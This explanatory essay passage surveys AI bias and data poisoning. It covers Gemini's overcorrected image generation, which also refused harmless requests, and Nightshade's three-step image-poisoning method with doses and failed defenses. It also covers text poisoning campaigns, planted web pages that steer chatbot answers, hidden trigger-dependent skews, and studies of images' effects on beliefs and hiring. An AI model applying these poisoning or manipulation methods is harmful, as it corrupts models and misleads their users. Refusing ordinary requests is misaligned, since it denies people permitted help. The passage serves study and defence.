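Developers can also skew a system while trying to balance it. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people after users posted pictures it had made of historical figures, including Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong, and that the system had also become too cautious and was refusing harmless requests.

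Google's aim was reasonable for a prompt such as "a doctor", which doesn't specify the person's race. But Google mistakenly applied the same correction to prompts whose historical setting largely determines race. Two years later, another Google model had nearly the opposite problem in Balestrio's audit, producing almost no racial variety for open-ended prompts.

The episode also shows that people notice some skews faster than others. A single picture of a Black soldier in a Nazi uniform is obviously wrong, but it takes hundreds of pictures to see that nearly all the people generated for the prompt "person" are White, because no one picture looks wrong.

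### Nightshade and the artists

Deliberate poisoning is also used outside research, and its best-known tool came from researchers who wanted to help artists. Artists can ask web crawlers not to collect their work, but the crawlers' operators are free to ignore the request, and artists have no reliable way to find out whether they did. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) proposes a tool to deter operators from ignoring these requests. It alters pictures so that a text-to-image model trained on enough of them learns the wrong meaning for a word.

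Suppose the word is "dog" and the model should draw cats instead. Captioning pictures of cats as dogs would be easy to spot, so Nightshade starts with genuine pictures of dogs:

1. It selects captions that are mostly about dogs, with little else to dilute the effect.
2. It has an open image generator produce typical pictures of cats.
3. It alters each dog picture slightly so that the generator's image feature extractor, the part that turns a picture into numbers, gives nearly the same output as for one of the cats.

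The last step works much as it does in Shadowcast, except that the model learns to draw the wrong thing instead of naming it.

Because the generated cats are so alike, the poisoned images all shift the model in the same direction. Genuine pictures of dogs vary a great deal, so they shift it in slightly different directions and their effects partly cancel out.

### How much Nightshade is enough

Shan and colleagues tested the attack on a model they trained from scratch on a million image-text pairs, and on three existing models that they updated with 100,000 new pairs each. With 50 poisoned pictures, the attack on a word succeeded roughly 70–80% of the time, and with 200 it succeeded more than 84% of the time. An attack that only swapped the captions needed 500 to 1,000 pictures. Poison made with one model still worked on another at least 72% of the time, which is important for artists because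 they can't know which model will train on their work.

The often-quoted dose of about 100 poisoned pictures applies to the updated models, which had only 100,000 new pairs to learn from, so the dose was 0.1% of the new data. For the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed rose in proportion to the amount of clean data. On average, the attack needed about 2 poisoned pictures for every 100 clean ones related to the concept.

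At that rate, common words are much harder to poison in a full training run. The team found "dog" in about 0.1% of the captions in a LAION subset with 600 million pairs, or about 600,000 captions. Two per cent of that is about 12,000 poisoned pictures, and counting related words such as "puppy" would raise the number. This estimate extrapolates a long way from a model trained on a million pairs. Still, it supports the idea that the amount of poison needed to target a common word grows with the number of genuine examples, unlike the amount needed for a rare trigger.

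Poisoning one word also affects related words. After an attack on "dog", prompts for "puppy" and "husky" produced the wrong images too, so a user can't avoid the problem by rewording the request. With 100 poisoned pictures, the attack worked 76% of the time on the words closest to the target and 5% of the time on distant ones.

The team also reports that 250 separate attacks, with 100 pictures each, left Stable Diffusion XL barely able to draw anything. But together the attacks added 25,000 poisoned pictures to 100,000 clean ones, so a fifth of the training data was poisoned.

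Common defenses did little to stop Nightshade. A similarity filter that also discarded 10% of the clean data caught only 47% of the poisoned pictures. Of 300 poisoned pictures added to the training data, about 159 got through, which was still enough for the attack to work. The filter relies on features from a model like CLIP, which don't match well with the image-generator features that Nightshade alters. Replacing every caption with one written by a captioning model reduced the attack's success by less than 6%, since the model still captioned poisoned pictures of dogs as "dog". Shan and colleagues acknowledge that a filter designed to detect Nightshade's alterations might do better.

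### Whether Nightshade has damaged a commercial model

The team released Nightshade as a free application, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days. Several companies in creative industries began discussing its use on their own material. Artists clearly wanted such a tool, but downloads are a poor measure of its effect, because some people will have installed it and never used it, and some altered pictures will be on pages that no crawler has visited since.

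The experiments don't settle the matter either, because the team tested open models and one it trained itself, and put the poison directly in the training data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that AI companies filter and review their data, which makes commercial systems considerably harder to poison. Artists would also have to coordinate, because every poisoned picture of a dog in the tests pushed the model towards the same wrong concept. The attack would lose some of its strength if one artist's dogs pushed the model towards cats and another's towards handbags.

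A successful Nightshade attack should be easy to notice. If a popular image generator began drawing cats for people who had asked for dogs, users would complain within hours, and the company could return to an earlier version. Nightshade is meant to deter companies from taking pictures without permission, so its effects have to be noticeable. Someone who wanted to change how a model portrays women would want the change to go unnoticed.

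### Poison Fountain and the Reddit groups

More recent campaigns mainly target text. Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, gives website owners links to hide in their pages. The links lead crawlers to what the project calls a practically endless supply of poisoned training data. According to Futurism, the data is computer code with logic errors and other bugs, meant to damage language models that train on it. An anonymous insider told The Register that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies. They regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to weaken it. At launch, it was unclear how many sites would take part or whether AI companies could easily remove the bad code.

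AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported in August that r/poisonai, a Reddit community devoted to poisoning AI, had gained 46,000 followers since January. Its members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7 after a bite from Vice President JD Vance, who had supposedly died of rabies two days earlier at the age of 205. For a time, DuckDuckGo's AI search summaries included the claim that Trump had died of rabies.

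Reddit took no action against the group because it considers the posts obvious satire. A human reader would probably agree, given details such as a man aged 205, but the system still repeated the claim.

### Poisoned training or poisoned search results

DuckDuckGo's false summary almost certainly came from posts that the system looked up while answering, although AdNews describes the company's language model as having "absorbed" the story. The timing makes it very unlikely that anyone poisoned a model's training, since Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, wrote about the error on June 25, less than three weeks after the supposed death. He also notes that DuckDuckGo uses finished models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral.

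Schneier's post *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes an experiment in which a journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page that falsely ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app was repeating the claim. Despite the post's title, this was not training-data poisoning, because a day is far too short for a new page to pass through the training of a large model.

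In Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an expert from a Chinese government research institute insists on this distinction. He compares the manipulation to giving the system a doctored reference room. When many pages repeat a claim in a tidy format, the system may present it as a consensus. The article investigates firms that publish fake reviews and invent experts to get chatbots to recommend their clients' products. One AI's list of recommended smart wristbands included a product that did not exist.

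Orr Bueno (2026), in *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching*, reports that a marketing firm working for the Israeli government created a fake American think tank, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which published more than 100 unsigned reports in little over a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants. The case shows that governments are interested in slanting what AI systems tell people, but not that the reports changed any answers.

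All these campaigns used text, and none tried to change how a vision-language model portrays a group of people. The nearest equivalent for images is adding altered pictures to a search database, as Lazzaro and colleagues did in their experiments. An attacker who wants quick results has good reason to prefer this route, because a planted page or picture can take effect within a day and they can check whether it worked. Someone who poisons training data might wait months for a new model and never learn whether it was trained on their material.

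### Why a lack of known cases proves little

There are no good figures for how common poisoning is. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* states that none of the analyst reports and surveys the company checked gives a figure. Vectra sells security products, so it would have had an incentive to quote an alarming number if it had found one.

A lack of known cases is reassuring only if someone would probably have found a real one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that someone has planted a social skew in a particular commercial generator. If outsiders would discover such a skew 90% of the time, then hearing of no discovery lowers the chance to about 1%:

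(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) = 0.011

If they would discover it only 5% of the time, the chance falls from 10% to 9.5%, which is hardly a change at all.

The chance of discovery is probably much nearer the lower figure. Outsiders can't search private training data for suspicious pictures. They can only test the finished system, where a planted skew looks like any other. Comparing a new version with an old one doesn't isolate the cause either because, as Alvero and colleagues point out, a company may change the data, filters, tuning and model design all at once.

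A skew that depends on a trigger is even harder to find. Balestrio's 1,600 pictures per system came from four short prompts, and the main set in the beauty audit used a single sentence with different groups and jobs filled in. Neither would reveal a planted skew that appears only when a prompt contains both "doctor" and "reading".

An expert interviewed by Fortune (2025) similarly worries that someone could make a language model less helpful to people whose questions suggest a particular language or culture. He thinks an outright refusal would be fairly easy to detect, but slightly worse help would not. Each user sees only their own answers, and an unhelpful one looks like an ordinary failure.

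Companies are much better placed than outsiders to look for bias caused by data poisoning, because they have the training data and earlier versions of their models. But a company that found such bias would have little commercial reason to announce it, and could quietly retrain the model instead.

### What gendered pictures do to beliefs

Skewed pictures matter more if they change what people think. Evidence on viewers comes first from ordinary image search.

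In a 2024 *Nature* study by Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues, some participants searched Google Images for pictures of occupations, others searched Google News for written descriptions of them, and a control group searched for unrelated objects. All participants then moved a slider between "male" and "female" to show which gender they associated with each occupation. The study had 450 participants, according to Scimex's *Online images aren't keeping up when it comes to addressing gender bias*.

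People who had searched for images gave more gendered answers than people who had read news text or people in the control group. The comparison with the control group rules out the possibility that images and text differed only because reading the news weakens stereotypes. According to Stanford University (2024), an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair words with categories, also showed stronger bias after image searches. Some of the effect remained three days later.

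The experiment checked for effects after three days, which is longer than many experiments of this kind. However, participants who link plumbers with men may simply be describing the workforce accurately, and moving a slider further towards "male" doesn't show that they would turn down a female plumber. The images also came from a search engine, and people may react differently to images they know are AI-generated.

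### What generated faces do to hiring decisions

Alvero and colleagues asked 570 US adults to assess applicants for a customer-service job from a photograph and a short list of qualifications. After four practice candidates, the researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. Each group saw eight profiles with one kind of picture: ordinary photographs, retouched versions of the same photographs, or AI-generated faces. All three groups also saw the same 12 real candidates, mixed in with the eight. The researchers tested whether the eight profiles changed how people judged those 12.

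The results for those 12 candidates were:

| Pictures on the other profiles | Advanced to interview | Change in hireability rating | Change in trustworthiness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 77.4% | – | – |
| Retouched photographs | 78.2% | About 0 | About 0 |
| AI-generated faces | 72.5% | −0.15 points | −0.17 points |

Seeing the generated faces reduced the real candidates' interviews by about five in every hundred. The evidence is strongest for trustworthiness (p = 0.007). The results for hireability (p = 0.042) and interviews (p = 0.037) are only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so repeating the experiment could easily show a smaller effect or none.

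The most likely explanation is contrast, since an ordinary face may look worse beside a very attractive one. Participants rated candidates with generated faces slightly more hireable and trustworthy than the same profiles with ordinary photographs, so they didn't seem to dislike the generated faces themselves.

Retouching was a much weaker treatment than using AI-generated faces, so the results for the retouched pictures don't show that only AI-generated faces have this effect. Retouching raised the automated attractiveness score by just 0.127 points on a five-point scale. Human raters gave the generated faces an average of 5.75 out of 7, compared with 2.99 for the real ones. Photographs of professional models might have lowered the ratings as much as the generated faces did.

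The team also chose those eight faces for being unusually attractive. Even the generator that people rated highest averaged only about 5.2, so ordinary generated pictures would probably have a weaker effect. The experiment lasted one session and involved one job, and participants saw the generated faces alongside the people they were judging. Someone who scrolls past an AI-generated advert in the morning and reads applications in the afternoon might not be affected at all.
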